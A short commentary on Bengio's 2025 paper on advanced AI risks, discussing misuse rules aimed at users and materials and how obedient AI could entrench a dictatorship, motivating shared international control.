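*Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025) describes three kinds of catastrophe: loss of control, destruction by weak groups such as terrorists, and the concentration of power among strong ones. The last two could happen even if every developer used a safe design and no AI ever disobeyed.

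Terrorists don't need to build an AI system if they can use someone else's safe one. Rules against misuse therefore have to apply to users and to the materials they need. Bengio's FAQ suggests, for example, that only registered people should be able to order synthetic biology products. Such a rule would work equally well against someone with an unsafe system. It also puts no burden on developers, so the race-to-the-bottom argument hardly applies to it.

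Concentration of power is harder to prevent with rules, because the offender might be the government that enforces them. A dictator who depends on soldiers and officials has to worry that they will refuse his orders. AI that reliably obeys would remove that worry, so a safe design could make a dictatorship more secure. A licence or a fine can't stop a government that controls the courts. Other countries might stop it, but only if they had kept enough AI of their own to resist it. This is a large part of why Bengio wants a coalition to share control.
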